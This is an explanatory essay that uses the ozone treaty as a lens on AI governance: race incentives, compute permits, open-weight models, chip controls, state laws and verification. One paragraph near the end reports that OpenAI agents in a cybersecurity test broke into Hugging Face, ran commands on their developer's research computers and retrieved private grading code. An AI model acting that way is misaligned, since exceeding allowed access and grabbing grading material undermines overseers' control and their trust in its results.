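In a September 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dlal marked the anniversary of the Montreal Protocol. One commenter replied that ozone was a poor guide to AI because it had been "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", with few plants and simple substitutes. Another answered that AI is also concentrated, in a handful of labs in one country, and that governments could fairly easily pause most of them for a while.

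Protecting the ozone layer was harder than the first commenter suggested. CFC makers resisted regulation for more than a decade. *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* disputes the common belief that substitutes were ready before the controls, and credits the treaty with driving the search for them. Enthusiasts also simplify the history. Only about two dozen governments signed the treaty in Montreal in 1987, and the rest joined over the following decades, but according to the description of a Your Undivided Attention podcast episode on ozone and AI, all 198 parties signed there that year.

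The reply that AI is concentrated in a few labs also has a weakness, because a government able to pause those labs might not want to.

### Rivalry between two governments

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that competition makes binding international limits nearly impossible for now. The United States has little reason to restrict its AI industry by treaty when it could regulate the same companies at home. China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. Wilkinson and colleagues expect governments to act only after a crisis, and recommend drafting agreements in advance.

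The history of the Montreal Protocol gives this view some support, since the ozone hole was discovered before DuPont changed its position and the treaty was signed. But scientists had already described the problem, and companies had been studying substitutes for years. An AI crisis might create the same urgency when no comparable remedy is available.

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, describes AI development as a race in which each competitor may do better by speeding up whatever the others do. Dasdan counts states, universities and open-source groups as well as the leading labs, so there are many competitors. But even two could have the same problem. The invented payoffs below are for one of two developers:

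| | Both hold back | Only this one races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared danger | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Racing costs each developer 2 in expected harm | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

If two developers face no shared danger, each gets a higher payoff from racing, whether its rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). If racing by either developer exposes both to an expected loss of 2, holding back becomes the better choice, but only if the rival also holds back (3 against 2). An agreement then depends more on trust and good monitoring than on penalties. Dasdan notes that researchers disagree about which situation is closer to real AI development.

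The two rows in this example have the same number of developers but differ in how dangerous the developers believe the race to be. DuPont also changed its position when its scientists became more worried, although it had other reasons to do so.

A treaty would also need acceptable terms for withdrawing from it and for relaxing its limits. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers an agreement to cap training compute that NATO members and China might sign. Finke suggests requiring four months' notice for withdrawal, because the fastest frontier data center so far took about that long to build. Signatories could then respond if an outsider was catching up. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could aim to eliminate CFCs permanently, but most people who want to limit AI still hope to use more capable systems once they are safe, so signatories would have to agree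 on when to relax the cap. None of the eight earlier agreements or groups of agreements that Finke reviewed, including Montreal, sets specific conditions for ending it altogether.

### Nothing else to sell

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific agreement, alternative technologies and help for countries that would bear the costs. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) adds the treaty's clearly defined scope. All of these are less settled for AI, but the lack of a substitute may matter most to the companies. A refrigerator maker could replace CFC-12 with another gas and sell almost the same refrigerator, while AI developers have no agreed safer product that does everything a frontier model does.

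A company that profits from a product cannot gain from a ban on it unless there is a market for a replacement. The profits at stake in AI chips are also large. By Huxiu's figures, Nvidia keeps about $22,500 of the price of each top chip after production costs, while the two main CFCs had earned their producers little since the late 1970s.

OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, so in this respect they are more like coal companies than DuPont. Google and Meta have other large businesses and could survive a limit on frontier models more easily. This comparison is an inference from what the companies sell and does not show how any of them would respond to a treaty.

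A narrower rule could still give some companies an advantage. If governments required stronger security or independent testing, the largest developers could afford it more easily than smaller rivals, much as BP and Shell could afford methane inspections. A requirement to use safer training methods would be more like the CFC case if those methods worked about as well as existing ones.

### Permits for compute

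In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes a cap on the compute used for high-stakes training runs. Regulators would auction permits, which developers could trade. The number of permits a developer needed would depend on how risky independent evaluators judged its work to be.

A developer planning a run of 2 × 10²⁶ calculations with a risk multiplier of 1.5 would need permits for 3 × 10²⁶. If it improved its safeguards and the multiplier fell to 0.75, it would need permits for only 1.5 × 10²⁶. It could sell the other half and so earn money from its safety work.

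EPA also weighted its CFC quotas, but it based the weights on the chemistry of the ozone layer. An AI multiplier would depend on tests of a model that does not yet exist when the developer buys its permits. Belfield notes that developers often discover what a system can do only after training it. An evaluator could judge the company's safeguards and earlier models, but an unexpected ability in the new model might make the original multiplier much too low.

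Christoph accepts that compute is not the same as harm and that developers might split their work to stay below a threshold. The plan would probably also meet more resistance than the sulfur dioxide program, which gave utilities nearly all their allowances for free.

### Models that anyone can copy

Every rule so far assumes that the powerful model stays with its developer. But anyone can download and run the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), users can then copy, change and share the model without the developer's knowledge.

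Released model weights resemble the CFC bank, the gas still held in existing equipment and products, because both remain in circulation after production ends. But the bank shrinks as gas escapes, and destroying a tonne of the gas reduces the bank by a tonne. Weights don't degrade, and if users deleted 99 of every 100 copies of a model, others could replace them from the remaining copies within hours. The stock of PCB waste also grew, but only by contaminating clean oil.

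This suggests that regulators have to act before a developer releases the weights, because collecting every copy afterwards is hopeless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls release irreversible, though it notes that hosting sites can deter many casual users by removing a model. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for everyone at once, while users of an open model may never install the fix. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) points out that customizing an open model can also remove its safeguards.

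Copies of a model still need chips to run on, so the harm does not grow in proportion to the number of copies. An old model may also become less dangerous as defenders repair the flaws it can exploit. The closer counterpart to the CFC bank may be the stock of chips already in data centers, which inspectors can count and which wear out over time.

Open models also weaken the argument that five to ten companies are enough. Since 2023, open-weight models and their makers have multiplied faster than closed models and their makers. In early 2026, the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and Chinese companies had become leading suppliers of open models. Finke relies on Emberson's (2026) estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the American leaders stopped, their rivals might therefore catch up within a year, provided they can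 get enough chips and do not depend on copying the leaders.

American companies already use Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to customize. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the adopters, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and warned that removing them later would take years. Owners of CFC chillers were similarly slow to replace equipment that still worked.

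Catching up gets cheaper as algorithms and chips improve. If the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability fell by two-thirds a year, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $12 million in four years. Meanwhile, training the most capable models takes increasing amounts of compute. Belfield estimates that OpenAI used 10,000 times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-2, and that developers could repeat that increase by 2030. The most capable models may therefore stay with a few rich companies, while many others become able to make models once considered dangerous. CFC production similarly spread to countries that had played little part in the Montreal talks, but those producers still needed chemical plants.

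*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares open weights to encryption, which spreads as files, rather than to uranium centrifuges. It concludes that governments should focus on hardware, because limits on open models alone would push users toward less visible sources.

### Chips outside American control

Chip making is more concentrated than model development, but the United States does not control all of it. Huawei makes AI chips in China without relying on American designers, though so far it makes few. Voronoi counted Huawei's shipments as 132,000 H100 equivalents, about 3 percent of the total. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

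Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. A Chinese developer can train a model on Nvidia chips in another country without importing or owning them, so chip sales records may not show who is using the chips.

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close this gap. It requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The chip seller is still easy to find, but enforcement also depends on data center operators knowing who their customers are, and a customer could hide its identity by renting through an intermediary. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such data centers,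 according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times. If they are right, the rule could slow a developer that American regulators cannot regulate directly.

The controls may also encourage China to build a separate supply chain, which Sastry and colleagues listed among the risks of regulating compute. American limits would then cover a smaller share of the world's chips, though China would first have to replace ASML's machines or manage without them.

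### Laws for large companies

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California already requires published plans and allows 15 days for incident reports.

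A revenue threshold exempts small companies from the paperwork, as EPA exempted the smallest refineries from its strictest lead limits, and keeps the number of regulated companies manageable. But it could miss companies with dangerous models. A well-funded new developer could train a very capable model before selling anything, and a company that gives away its model weights may earn little from them. A threshold based on training compute would cover the new developer but miss small models with dangerous specialized capabilities.

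The fine for a first violation in New York is at most $1 million, or 0.2 percent of revenue for a company just above the threshold. If hiding an incident saved a developer $10 million, the fine would not deter the developer even if regulators were certain to find out. The sulfur dioxide program deterred cheating because utilities had a meter in every chimney and the fine for each excess ton was far higher than the price of an allowance. Bad publicity or a lawsuit may deter a large AI developer more than the fine would.

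The companies are also active in politics, as Olson's theory would predict for an industry in which each company has so much at stake. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes many state AI rules, raised about $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 elections. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

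The money on each side shows that a concentrated industry can be divided. Carmakers and large refiners helped defeat Ethyl once their interests differed from those of the additive makers. Anthropic may have donated because it expects to gain from rules that its rivals would find harder to meet, or because of its stated concerns about safety.

### No air to sample

Air samples revealed both the illegal CFC-11 and the unexplained HFC-23. AI has no equivalent test, because a stolen or secretly trained model leaves no trace in the atmosphere, and a model's electricity use does not show whether it is dangerous.

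Large data centers are hard to hide. By September 2026, Epoch AI had estimates for 86 sites, which together hold about 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Inspectors could easily visit 86 sites, but the other 56 percent of compute is elsewhere, and they could not tell what the chips are computing by looking at a building. Published models also come with little information about their origins. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, examined its 4,000 most-downloaded models in May 2026 and found that few developers disclosed the hardware they had used for training.

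Belfield describes a possible check in which an auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. If a developer secretly used a tenth of its chips and the auditor tested 30 at random, the chance of picking none of those chips would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. The check works well for chips on the auditor's list but, like China's inspections of known CFC plants, would miss anything not on it.

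For now, regulators depend mostly on what developers report about themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, and the independent evaluator METR later investigated. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's research computers and retrieved private grading code. Hugging Face had a chance to notice an attack on its systems, but outsiders could learn what happened inside OpenAI only from the company or its staff.

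Arms control has also had difficulty detecting secret violations. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) found that the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections and relies on countries' own reports, failed to detect a secret Soviet weapons program, which defectors later exposed. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, and international inspectors then confirmed the violations. The United States rejected one proposal for checking biological facilities because it might have exposed companies' secrets, an objection that AI developers could also raise.

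Reports from insiders may therefore be the best available substitute for air samples. A frontier training run requires many engineers, and any of them could report a hidden incident if they felt safe doing so. California's law protects employees who make such reports.
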